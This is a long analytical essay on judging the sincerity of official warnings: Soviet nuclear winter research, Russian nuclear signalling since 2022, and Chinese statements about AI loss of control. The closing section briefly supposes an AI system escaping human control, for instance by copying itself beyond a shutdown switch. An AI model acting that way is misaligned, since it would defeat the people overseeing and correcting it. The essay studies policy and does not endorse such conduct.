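The Soviet model was a simplified version of an American one from 1971. It divided the atmosphere into two layers and the globe into large blocks, 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude. Simulating one year took about 40 hours on a Soviet BESM-6 computer, and Aleksandrov estimated that an American Cray-1 could do similar calculations in about eight minutes. The work was also hurried. Aleksandrov presented his results in Italy in August 1983, four months after attending a private review of the TTAPS results near Boston.

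Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's most serious mistake was to treat smoke and dust as if they absorbed all the sunlight that hit them. Smoke absorbs a good deal of it, but dust mostly scatters it. According to Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, an American climate scientist calculated that this was equivalent to assuming about 1,000 million tons of smoke, more than four times the TTAPS figure. The CIA put the equivalent at about 700 million tons.

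The mistake made the model's cloud too opaque. If a cloud has an absorption optical depth of τ, a fraction e^−τ of the sunlight from directly overhead passes through without being absorbed. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov used a depth of 7, which lets through about 0.1 per cent. When Stenchikov and an East German colleague corrected the mistake in 1985, they used 2.2, which lets through about 11 per cent.

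The American agencies contrasted the Soviet prediction that temperatures would fall by about 40°C over the United States with the fall of around 10°C in comparable Western studies. This probably overstates the difference, because the Soviet figure was for one region. The original Soviet model gave a maximum average fall of about 15°C over land in the Northern Hemisphere, and the corrected model gave 8 to 10°C, depending on the smoke's initial height. The corrected model also predicted that temperatures would return to normal within about 50 to 70 days.

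The strongest evidence of dishonesty is that Soviet scientists privately admitted their mistakes to Western colleagues but kept repeating the uncorrected results in public. According to Goure, other Soviet writers ignored the correction even after 1985. But Stenchikov published it in *The Night After*, a book edited by Velikhov that Goure considered propaganda. If Velikhov had been a spokesman determined to suppress the milder results, he probably would not have included them in his own book, although they appear only after 19 pages on the old model.

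The correction also shows that the Soviet scientists could have given a frightening warning without the mistake, since a sudden fall of 8 to 10°C in the growing season would devastate harvests. The agencies themselves thought that even if early research was wrong by a factor of ten, the temperature changes might still damage crops significantly in some areas. The scientists exaggerated the danger, but they could still have believed it was real.

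### The American assessment of December 1984

The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Energy's intelligence branch set out to determine what Soviet leaders thought of the nuclear winter hypothesis and how far they were exploiting it for propaganda. The agencies did not judge whether nuclear winter was real. Most of their information came from foreign scientists and diplomats and from media reports. They had also debriefed a recently defected Soviet scientist who knew the people and institutions doing the research.

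This gave them good evidence about the research programme. Aleksandrov told Goure that his group of about 20 people was made up of mathematicians and computer scientists, "and not a single meteorologist". The agencies found no coordination with Soviet nuclear weapons designers and little with other institutes. They noted that Soviet authorities had not approved experiments with large fires, which could have reduced the main uncertainty. Foreign scientists sometimes arrived at conferences to find that their Soviet hosts had already drafted the final report. This evidence suggested that the government was more interested in publicity than in finding out how bad a nuclear winter would be.

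The agencies knew much less about the leaders. Velikhov said he had briefed the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who had been chief of the General Staff until that year. Velikhov was the only source for this, and he had an interest in appearing influential. Even if he was telling the truth, the briefings would show only that the three men had heard of nuclear winter.

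The agencies wrote in their introduction that the leaders' "private, personal perceptions" were not known. But in their main conclusions they said they believed there was "a wide difference" between what Soviet officials said in public and what they believed in private. Their main evidence was that Soviet scientists had acknowledged substantial uncertainties. A scientist's doubts are poor evidence of what Gromyko or Ustinov believed, and a scientist can be uncertain about a danger while still thinking it likely.

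Soviet scientists also disagreed among themselves when they met American specialists in Moscow in August 1984. Moiseyev said he personally believed the 100-megaton scenario could cause a nuclear winter. Mikhail Budyko, a Soviet climatologist from outside the Computing Center, said that small differences in the models could greatly change the results, and he called for independent methods. Moiseyev was speaking to a foreign audience, so his statement does not show what he said in private, but it suggests that he was prepared to defend at least some of the public claims to experts.

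The agencies assumed that Soviet leaders had much the same scientific information as American leaders. They concluded that Soviet leaders probably expected a nuclear war to bring cold and darkness to some regions without ending life on earth. This was a reasonable guess, and if it was right, the leaders were letting their scientists exaggerate a danger that the leaders themselves believed was real but milder.

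### What would have shown that the leaders were worried

In May 1984 Ermarth's team had dismissed Soviet fears of war without saying what frightened leaders would have done. The agencies did better in their December assessment. They named two developments that might show growing Soviet concern about nuclear winter and described how Soviet weapons plans might change if the leaders came to believe in it.

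The best of these tests was whether Soviet civil defence food stocks increased greatly. Soviet planners had been preparing people to survive for about 30 days after an attack, when fallout would be the main problem. If cold and darkness destroyed a harvest, people would need food for about a year. Storing that much would be expensive, and doing it quietly would have no propaganda value in the West. Fallout alone gave planners no reason to store a year's food, although they might also have done so because they feared poor harvests or a long conventional war.

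In 1985 Goure saw no sign that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet civil defence. But he was working from published material, and the Soviet Union kept its emergency reserves secret, so he could easily have missed an increase in them. He also treated continued work on civil defence as at odds with the scientists' warnings. Velikhov had told the Washington forum that protection against nuclear weapons was unrealistic, yet four months later Radio Moscow was defending the civil defence programme. The two messages conflict, but leaders who feared a year without harvests would have wanted more civil defence, at least in the form of food, so its continuation is not evidence that they were unafraid.

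The other development was greater involvement by Hydromet, the state committee responsible for weather and climate. A government that wanted a reliable answer would presumably consult Hydromet's experienced climate scientists, but it could use Aleksandrov's mathematicians if it only wanted a quick result to publicise.

Hydromet became more involved, or at least tried to. In January 1985 a Soviet delegation to a meeting in Boston included a representative of its director, Yuri Izrael, and two scientists from its main observatory. Goure reports speculation there that Izrael might take charge of further research. But Velikhov had not provided new funding, and the Americans at the meeting noticed that senior Soviet scientists were competing for control. The agencies had predicted this competition a month earlier, because research money and membership of the Academy were at stake. Hydromet's scientists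 would therefore probably have attended even if nobody in the Politburo was worried.

At the same meeting, one Soviet scientist said that military representatives at an institute wanted to model smaller nuclear wars, to see whether these might affect the climate only regionally. The public Soviet position was that any use of nuclear weapons could cause a global catastrophe. The remark is second-hand, and the unnamed officers may not have spoken for the General Staff. If the remark is accurate, though, some Soviet officers doubted the public position but did not dismiss nuclear winter as propaganda for foreigners, since they wanted to know how many weapons they could use without causing it.

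Changes in weapons plans would have been harder to interpret. The agencies thought that if the Soviet Union was worried about nuclear winter, it might build less powerful and more accurate warheads, use non-nuclear warheads against some targets, or consider how easily a target would burn. Soviet designers were already moving towards lower yields and better accuracy for military reasons, so further changes of that kind would have been very weak evidence of worry. A decision to spare flammable cities would have been much stronger evidence, but Moscow would have kept it secret.

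### Why unchanged weapons plans proved little

Goure found no sign by 1985 that the theory of nuclear winter had affected Soviet nuclear strategy or slowed the building of new weapons. In March 1984 Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Academy (not the climate modeller), told its members that nuclear war might make the world uninhabitable, then urged them to develop defence technology that would deter an attack. Goure thought this sounded like a claim that more weapons were better than fewer.

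The agencies did not expect Soviet weapons policy to change, because the science was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders could see no response to nuclear winter in American weapons programmes. The second reason makes the lack of change weak evidence that Soviet leaders did not believe the warnings. As in the two-player game, a player who fears disaster may still race against a rival who has not stopped.

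Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst puts the probability that Soviet leaders believed in nuclear winter at 0.30. While American plans stay the same, leaders who believed in it would leave their own plans unchanged with probability 0.9, and leaders who did not would do so with probability 0.98. Seeing no change in Soviet plans lowers the analyst's estimate only to about 0.28. The United States did not cut its arsenal because of nuclear winter. If it had, the 0.9 might have been 0.4, and Soviet inaction would then have lowered the estimate to about 0.15.

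American weapons plans did not change either, so American officials would fail the same test of sincerity. But this does not show that they considered nuclear winter a myth, since they may have thought it unproven or been unwilling to act alone.

Soviet leaders also had a reason not to examine the question closely. Their military doctrine emphasised massive strikes, ideally before an American attack landed. If TTAPS was right, such strikes could have destroyed the Soviet Union even if no American missile reached it. The agencies expected Soviet officials to respond by demanding proof that scientists probably could not provide. Leaders in that position might avoid forming a belief at all, which is neither sincere alarm nor deliberate pretence.

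### Goure's studies and the claim about the KGB

The Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body that studied the effects of nuclear weapons, paid for both of Goure's reports. The distribution list of the first included Matlock and McFarlane at the White House. His sponsor therefore had an interest in the debate, but readers could check his most important finding. Soviet spokesmen said their scientists had independently confirmed the American results, and Sagan had publicly thanked them for it. Goure showed that Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had taken their war scenario, their figures for smoke and most of their model from American and other Western work. Five of the six sources they cited were Western. When Goure asked Velikhov privately in 1983 why the Soviets did not provide their own data, Velikhov answered, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way." Two models with nearly the same inputs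 were likely to agree, so their agreement did little to confirm the hypothesis.

Goure was less convincing when he inferred motives from what Soviet scientists did not say. At a televised discussion between Moscow and Washington in 1983, Sagan asked the Soviet scientists for data from old nuclear tests and large fires, and for the war scenarios they thought likely. After a tense pause, Izrael replied only that the discussions should continue. The scientists never supplied the information, and Goure counted this as evidence that the Soviet effort was not serious. But earlier in the same report he had explained that Soviet war scenarios were secret and that scientists could not use them in public, so even a scientist who was worried about nuclear winter could not have handed them over.

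In his 1985 report, Goure also treated the lack of public disagreement among Soviet scientists as suspicious. His update a year later described Budyko's doubts, the competition over funding, the officers' interest in smaller wars and the corrected model. He still thought Moscow saw nuclear winter primarily as a propaganda opportunity, but he now wrote that Soviet scientists had shown serious interest and concern.

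Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, claimed that the KGB had spread a false Soviet study of the climatic effects of nuclear war to Western peace groups and the journal *Ambio*, as part of its campaign against Pershing II missiles. He told this to the journalist Pete Earley for the book *Comrade J* (2008). If his claim were true, the Soviet government would have invented the danger it later claimed to have confirmed.

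The evidence from the 1980s suggests that the KGB did not create the warning. Goure was looking for Soviet manipulation and had read widely in Soviet publications, yet he found no major Soviet concern about the climate before 1983. Soviet firefighting manuals treated smoke from nuclear fires as a local problem, if they mentioned it at all. Georgi Golitsyn, the first Soviet scientist to address the subject in detail, drew on Crutzen and Birks for his figures in May 1983. The American agencies, which were able to question a scientist who had defected, also concluded that the Soviet work came almost entirely from American ideas. Tretyakov spoke roughly 25 years after the events. The KGB may well have helped to spread the warning once it existed, but his testimony is not enough to show that the KGB created it.

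Aleksandrov might have been able to explain what his superiors believed, but he disappeared in Madrid on 31 March 1985, and nobody has established what happened to him. *The Night After*, written by Soviet scientists, omits his name even where it discusses his model.

In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, Mikhail Gorbachev said that nuclear winter had influenced him, recalling the Soviet and American models as a great stimulus to act against nuclear weapons. The results could easily have reached him through Velikhov, who had become one of his scientific advisers. But Gorbachev was speaking long after the events, about a subject that flattered him, and economic pressure had also given him strong reasons to cut weapons. His remark is better evidence that he took the danger seriously than that this concern caused any particular treaty. It provides no evidence about Andropov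 or Ustinov, who both died before he took power.

### What climate scientists think now

Stenchikov later moved to the United States and continued to work on the problem. *Nuclear Winter Revisited with a Modern Climate Model and Current Nuclear Arsenals* (2007), which he wrote with Alan Robock and Luke Oman, found that a large nuclear war could still cause catastrophic cooling that would last for years rather than months. He no longer had Soviet superiors to please, so his later work is some evidence that he had believed in the danger in 1983, although he also had a scientific reputation to defend.

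More recent studies have focused on food. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger. These estimates depend on how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the stratosphere, too little to cause a nuclear winter. Other scientists replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel in the cities. In 1984, the American agencies had named the same step, from burnable material to smoke clouds, as the greatest source of uncertainty.

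The Soviet government therefore ran a propaganda campaign about a danger that many climate scientists still consider real. Its spokesmen were wrong to call the science settled and to present borrowed results as independent confirmation. Moiseyev's claim that 100 to 150 megatons would end life on earth went far beyond what the later models support, including Stenchikov's.

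## Russian nuclear warnings during the war in Ukraine

Russian leaders have warned of nuclear danger since they invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Nobody can check these warnings by redoing calculations, as other scientists could with the Soviet warnings of nuclear winter, because the danger depends mostly on what Russian leaders decide. Fear of this danger was also obviously useful to them, since they wanted to keep NATO's forces out of the war and its weapons out of Ukraine.

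### Threats and warnings since 2022

A leader's threat to use nuclear weapons is sincere if he intends to carry it out, while his warning that somebody else's actions could end in nuclear war is sincere if he believes it. Horovitz and Smetana distinguish such threats from such warnings in *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, a catalogue of nuclear signals from autumn 2021 to January 2025. They class a Russian statement as coercive if it sets a condition for nuclear use that is more specific than Russia's published doctrine or goes beyond it. They class a statement as escalation risk if it dramatises the danger of events running out of control but expresses no intention to use nuclear weapons.

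These are some of the main Russian signals:

- 24 February 2022 (threat): Announcing the invasion, President Vladimir Putin said that anyone who interfered would face consequences "you have never faced in your history". This warning did not name nuclear weapons, although he called Russia one of the most powerful nuclear states elsewhere in the speech. Horovitz and Smetana treat the warning as a good example of a coercive signal.
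- 27 February 2022 (act): Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a "special regime of combat duty". According to ICDS's *Russia’s Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), an article from an Estonian research centre, the phrase matched nothing in established Russian doctrine, and the order did not make clear what had changed.
- February to September 2022 (warnings): Russian policymakers said repeatedly that any clash between Russian and NATO forces would risk nuclear war, as SWP (2022), a German foreign policy institute, found.
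- 21 September 2022 (threat): Putin said that Russia would defend its territorial integrity with "all weapon systems available to us" and added, "This is not a bluff."
- 27 October 2022 (reassurance): Putin said that Russia had never raised the use of nuclear weapons on its own initiative. "All we did was hint", he explained, in response to Western leaders.
- February 2024 (warning): Putin said that Western talk of sending troops "really threatens a conflict with nuclear weapons, and thus the destruction of civilisation". *Russian Nuclear Weapons* quotes the passage.
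- November 2024 (policy and act): Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine. Two days later Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new missile able to carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.
- Late 2025 (acts): Russia showed off two nuclear-powered weapons, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, regards these displays as a failed attempt at intimidation.
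- May 2026 (act): Russia fired the Oreshnik for the third time, at the Kyiv region, according to the blog essay *Russia's Oreshnik and the grammar of escalation* (2026).

Putin's warning that Western troops in Ukraine could lead to the destruction of civilisation is hard to place in one category. That could happen only if somebody launched nuclear weapons, and he had just said in the same speech that Russian weapons could reach the countries that sent troops. He was presenting a possible Russian decision as a consequence of a Western one.

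The totals also depend on how a threat is defined. Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, reports in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) that Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. He thinks only one of these, the threat of September 2022, materially changed the risk of nuclear war. The SWP catalogue contains 452 statements, but some are Western. CSIS, a research centre in Washington, collected nearly 450 public statements from the first 18 months of the war alone.

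*Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) classifies most of the Russian signals as escalation risk, though Horovitz and Smetana acknowledge that the coding is partly subjective. The finding matters for judging Russian credibility. If most of the 135 signals were warnings or reminders of Russia's arsenal, Moscow had nothing to carry out in those cases. Describing all 135 as threats that Moscow never carried out would probably lead people to conclude that it bluffs all the time.

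### The threat that leaves something to chance

Russia could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a shipment of tanks, because the United States could destroy Russia in return. Thomas Schelling described a way around this problem, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still make one slightly more likely, for example by putting forces on alert during a crisis, when a tired officer may misread a radar screen. This endangers both sides, and by claiming that he cannot or will not back down, the leader leaves it to the other side to end the danger by yielding.

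A Russian warning can deter a Western government even if it raises the government's estimate of the risk of nuclear war only slightly. Suppose the government values a delivery of missiles at 1 and a nuclear war at minus 200. It will send the missiles only if it thinks they add less than 0.5 percentage points to the chance of war. If a warning raises its estimate of that added risk from 0.2 to 0.8 points, it will keep the missiles at home, even though it still thinks war very unlikely. The warning therefore only has to stop the government from ruling out a nuclear war. ICDS describes Russia's early signalling in similar terms and regards its vagueness as deliberate.

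Under Schelling's mechanism, warning that events may run out of control shows resolve, the willingness to run risks rather than give way, only if the speaker also makes that outcome more likely and so runs a risk too. An alert might do so, but the order of 27 February 2022 had little visible effect on Russian forces. *Competition in Risk Taking* (2022) reports that the US Department of Defense nevertheless cancelled a routine test of a long-range missile because it was worried that Moscow might misinterpret it.

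Western governments sent nuclear signals of their own. According to Perkovich, President Emmanuel Macron ordered two French nuclear-armed submarines in March 2022 to join the one already on patrol. France did not announce the deployment, but Macron meant Russian officials to detect it.

Putin's speeches are consistent with both sincere fear and calculation. Whether he really feared that Western arms would draw NATO into the war and that nobody could then control it, or thought this very unlikely, he had good reason to warn Western voters about it, because their fear would limit the supply of arms. CSIS found that Russian officials adjusted their nuclear signalling at key points in the war, and CIDP, a research centre at a Canadian university, identifies two peaks in the signalling, at the start of the invasion and in September to October 2022. This timing also fits both explanations, because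 a leader whose army is retreating has more to fear and more need to frighten others.

Some of Russia's nuclear warnings were probably meant only for a domestic audience. ICDS notes that nuclear weapons are among the clearest signs of Russia's status as a great power, so threatening to use them can reassure Russians and justify the war. Foreign ministries cannot easily tell which audience a speech was meant for.

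### What American officials reported about autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through near Kharkiv and were advancing on Kherson, the only regional capital Russia had captured. At the end of that month Putin declared Kherson and three other Ukrainian regions part of Russia. As *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* explains, Ukraine was now retaking land that Russian law treated as Russian territory, and Russian doctrine reserves nuclear weapons for threats to Russia itself. On 1 October Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, publicly called for Russia to use a low-yield nuclear weapon.

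The best-attributed evidence of American alarm comes from President Joe Biden and William Burns, then the director of the CIA. On 6 October 2022, Biden told supporters in New York that the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis. *Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as adding that Putin was "not joking" about tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and designed for battlefields. Burns said in London in September 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk of the potential use of tactical nuclear weapons" in autumn 2022 (The Cipher Brief, *When Spymasters Talk*). He also called Putin a bully who would continue to "saber-rattle", and The Washington Times (2024) reported that he described more recent Russian threats as far less plausible.

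Burns knew the secret intelligence, but he also had a reason to exaggerate. By 2024 critics were accusing the administration of having been too timid, and its best defence was that the danger in 2022 had been real. However, he dismissed the later threats, which makes it less likely that he was exaggerating, since an official who wanted only to justify caution would have had reason to call those serious too.

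The details come from unnamed officials. *Biden's Armageddon Moment* (Sanger, 2024), published in the New York Times, reported that the United States had intercepted frequent conversations in the Russian military about using nuclear weapons. Some involved the units that would move or deploy the weapons. In the most alarming, one of Russia's most senior commanders discussed the logistics of detonating a weapon on the battlefield. A CNN report by Sciutto from the same month, *US prepared 'rigorously' for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*, quoted a senior official who attributed such discussions to "lower levels of the Russian system". The accounts differ on how senior the speakers were, although the official may have meant anyone below Putin. Both journalists relied on officials from one administration and could have spoken to the same people, so the accounts do not fully confirm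 each other.

Intercepted conversations are the closest thing to a private record in this case, but officers plan for many things their leaders never order. American officials also met that autumn to discuss a possible nuclear attack, and a Russian who had overheard a few minutes of one meeting could easily have misjudged Biden's intentions.

Sciutto's source said that the United States never saw Russia take steps to mobilise its nuclear forces. This is only partly reassuring, because the same official admitted that American intelligence might have missed preparations to use one or a few small weapons, which Russia could move quietly and fire from launchers already near the front. Perkovich adds that he has heard "vague allusions" to intelligence about activity that might have been preparation, but this is hearsay and fits poorly with what the official said.

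In October 2022, Sergei Shoigu, the Russian defence minister, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to warn that Kyiv might set off a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. American officials thought the story was false, and this worried them more, because they could think of few reasons to invent it except as a pretext or cover for something Russia was considering itself. An insincere warning can therefore be evidence of a real danger, though not the one the speaker describes.

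The probability most often repeated from that autumn is 50 per cent. According to Perkovich, American intelligence agencies told Biden that the chance of Russian nuclear use was up to 50 per cent if Russian lines failed dramatically and Russia's hold on Crimea was in doubt. Hennigan (2024) wrote that the odds were 50-50 if Ukrainian forces broke through the defences of Crimea. People often drop the condition when they repeat the figure. An analyst who saw a 20 per cent chance of such a collapse, and almost no chance of nuclear use without one, would put the overall probability at about 10 per cent.

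Washington tried to lower the risk of nuclear use. Biden sent Burns to meet Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, and other senior officials called their Russian counterparts. The administration also urged China and India to speak to Moscow. One of Sciutto's sources thought this might have affected Russian thinking but said, "I can't demonstrate this positively."

### Lines that Ukraine and its allies crossed

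In November 2022 Ukraine retook the city of Kherson, which Putin had annexed six weeks earlier, and Russia did not use every weapon it had. Taken literally, the threat of 21 September was therefore false. But Russian troops had withdrawn across the Dnipro river before Ukrainian forces could trap them, and Crimea was not in immediate danger. The 50 per cent estimate was conditional on a collapse that never happened, so the outcome is almost no evidence of whether the estimate was right.

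Over the next two years Western governments sent weapons they had previously thought too provocative. ICDS notes that they supplied increasingly advanced systems and relaxed restrictions on their use, and that Ukrainian strikes on Crimea and on Russia itself did not bring the response Russian officials had implied.

The revised doctrine of November 2024 appeared to lower the threshold for nuclear use. The previous version allowed Russia to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack that put the state's existence at risk. The new version requires only a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, which clearly describes Ukraine and the United States. On the day Putin approved the new doctrine, Ukraine fired American long-range missiles into Russia, which Biden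 had recently permitted.

Two days later, Russia responded by firing an Oreshnik missile without a nuclear warhead. The strike backed Russia's warnings with action, since it used a scarce missile and showed that Russia could hit Ukraine with a weapon built for nuclear use. On a broad reading of "critical threat", the new doctrine allowed Putin to go much further, but it did not commit him to doing so.

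In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's long-range bombers with drones in Operation Spiderweb. *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)* lists this among the red lines that Ukraine crossed without a nuclear response. The attack came closer to Russia's stated conditions for nuclear use than most of the arms deliveries did, because Russian doctrine lists attacks that would undermine its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons as a possible reason to use them. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so its leaders could reasonably decide that the attack had not undermined that ability.

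Some Russian specialists seem to have concluded that the warnings were losing their effect. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, describes Russian military elites arguing over how to restore the credibility of the country's nuclear signalling. They would have little reason to argue about this if they thought Western governments still believed the threats. The debate does not show that the threats were insincere, because a government can sincerely make a threat that others do not believe.

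NATO countries did not send their own forces to fight Russia. SWP concluded that Russian nuclear rhetoric in the first seven months of the war was meant mainly to prevent such intervention. CNA judges that the threats did deter intervention but failed to stop arms deliveries to Ukraine. However, Biden had his own reasons to avoid a war with a nuclear-armed Russia, and he might have stayed out even if Putin had never mentioned nuclear weapons.

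### Bluff, or caution that prevented the test

Critics of Western policy infer from these events that Putin was bluffing. Desyatnikov argues that Putin's "nuclear theater" constrained Biden's support for Ukraine until it became obvious that the threats were hollow. The Liberal Patriot's *Against Escalation Management* contends that adjusting military aid to avoid provoking the Kremlin only increased the risk it was meant to reduce. Moscow did tolerate many things it had described as intolerable, which supports this view.

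The opposing view is that Western caution prevented a dangerous test of Russia's warnings. Stein (2023), in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, describes the Biden administration as "learning by doing". It wanted to help Ukraine and avoid a war between Russia and NATO, but it could not know in advance where Putin's threshold for escalation lay. Western support grew in stages, so Moscow had time to get used to each new weapon before the next arrived. If a threshold existed, this gradual approach was a good way to avoid crossing it. Russia tolerated long-range missiles in late 2024, but that does not show it would have tolerated them in October 2022, when its army was close to collapse.

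Western governments also chose which of Moscow's lines to cross, presumably those where they thought a nuclear response least likely. The crossed lines are therefore a biased sample of all the lines Moscow drew, and its response to those crossings may not indicate how it would respond if the others were crossed.

American caution may still have lasted too long. *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine* defends the early restraint as a response to new dangers but finds that American policy looked overcautious from early 2023. Both judgements can be correct, because a policy that is reasonable when little is known can become too cautious as evidence accumulates.

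The National Interest's *The Perils Of Escalation With Russia Are Still Very Real* offers another argument for caution, which is that each crossed line may add to the pressure on Moscow until it acts to restore its credibility. This could be true, but its supporters can explain any number of peaceful crossings as pressure building up, so the argument needs separate evidence, such as signs that Russian leaders were becoming more willing to risk escalation.

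### Why non-use does not settle the question

Schelling's kind of threat usually ends without a catastrophe even when the danger is real. A leader who sincerely believes that an arms delivery carries a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war still expects no nuclear war 19 times out of 20.

Suppose an observer starts with a 0.50 probability that the danger is real, where a real danger means a 5 per cent chance of nuclear use each time a line is crossed and no danger means zero chance. After one peaceful crossing, the observer's probability falls to about 0.49. After ten it falls to about 0.37, provided that the crossings are independent, which they were not. If the observer had instead understood Putin to mean that each crossing carried a 50 per cent chance of nuclear use, one peaceful crossing would lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.33, and ten would almost rule out that reading. The events since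 2022 are therefore strong evidence against the most literal version of the Russian threats, but only weak evidence against the claim that the war carried a small risk of nuclear use.

A nuclear strike would not have proved that Putin's earlier warnings were sincere either, because he could have been bluffing in February 2022 and changed his mind after a defeat in October.

Perkovich proposes more useful evidence than the outcome for judging such warnings. For words, he asks whether the speaker can order a launch, makes a clear demand, and would have to act at once, and whether the losses meet the speaker's own stated criteria for nuclear use. For physical steps, he asks whether the state kept them secret, and whether they are rare, hard to detect, involve the nuclear weapons themselves, and are better suited to an attack than to protecting the weapons from one. By these criteria, Medvedev's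 talk of nuclear war is mostly noise because he could not order a launch. The public order of February 2022 was a gesture by the same criteria.

Participants sometimes explain such gestures later. In 1985 Henry Kissinger said that when the United States put its forces on alert during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, it wanted Soviet intelligence to notice and was "far from a decision to go to nuclear war". Perkovich calls Kissinger often duplicitous but finds this account plausible. A similar admission from Moscow would help explain the order of February 2022. It might help less with the warnings of that autumn because, as Perkovich notes, leaders do not always know what they will do if their first plans fail. If Putin had not decided how he would respond to a collapse of the front, no document will show what he intended.

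## Chinese official warnings about losing control of AI

Putin could order his own forces to fire the nuclear weapons he warned about. No leader would deliberately cause a loss of control over AI, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, so a Chinese official who warns of it is not making a threat. The warning could still serve China's interests, because China is behind the United States in AI and wants more say in the rules for it.

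Xi Jinping told President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that their two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

It is hard to test whether Xi meant this, because he did not say how likely loss of control is, when it might happen or how much harm it would do. A leader could honestly say the same thing whether he privately put the chance at one in a thousand or one in three. Observers can learn more from the officials and experts who have had to write down what the danger is and what engineers should do about it.

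### Leaders, standards bodies, scientists and the army

Xi had made a narrower statement about human control in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. Other Chinese leaders have talked more about access to technology than about danger. On 13 November 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, urged American visitors to support more dialogue on AI and criticised the habit of turning technology into a security issue, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by Vietnam's national radio. His criticism applies to American export controls at least as much as to anything an AI system might do.

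The most detailed official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre released it in September 2025. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the contributors included leading laboratories and universities, as well as Alibaba and Huawei.

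The framework covers nearly thirty risks, from job losses to terrorists learning about chemical weapons. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts loss of control at the top of its list and calls for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, it proposes "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control". Such a switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time and the system has not already copied itself elsewhere, and both conditions are harder to guarantee than the switch itself.

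Some Chinese scientists had spoken of the danger earlier. In May 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A year later the computer scientist Andrew Yao co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. The article, published in *Science*, warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Both texts appeared before the first version of the framework was published in September 2024, so the scientists were not repeating it, although their warnings reveal little about what Xi believes.

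The People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Liao thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions people must make. An army that wants speed has a reason to resist such limits, whatever Xi says about human control. As in Moscow in 1983, different parts of the state may disagree about whether to believe the warning.

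### Evidence that the concern is sincere

Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, consider the framework's intended audience a key question. The framework is part of China's diplomacy if it was written mainly for foreigners, but is more likely to reflect its drafters' actual views if it was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers.

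The two authors conclude that the audience was mainly domestic. The regulator released the framework during a domestic event, China's annual Cybersecurity Week, even though the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week. China used the UN meetings to present a vaguer initiative on spreading AI through the economy. The framework's first version had also led to work on Chinese standards. TC260 published a draft plan for them four months later, and some, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

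Soviet officials, by contrast, promoted nuclear winter mainly abroad. If the Chinese warnings were meant only for foreigners, the regulator would have had little reason to ask Chinese engineers to work out the details.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese-language guide to the framework that its treatment of extreme risks was one of the most important updates. He thought it had brought existential risks, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour, into policy.

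Chinese developers have released many open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and the government has generally supported this. Yet the framework also includes China's first authoritative discussion of the risks of open models, and its drafters say these models will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" A warning about a rival's technology would have been more convenient, so this one is evidence of sincerity, though more about misuse than about loss of control. The framework proposes a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

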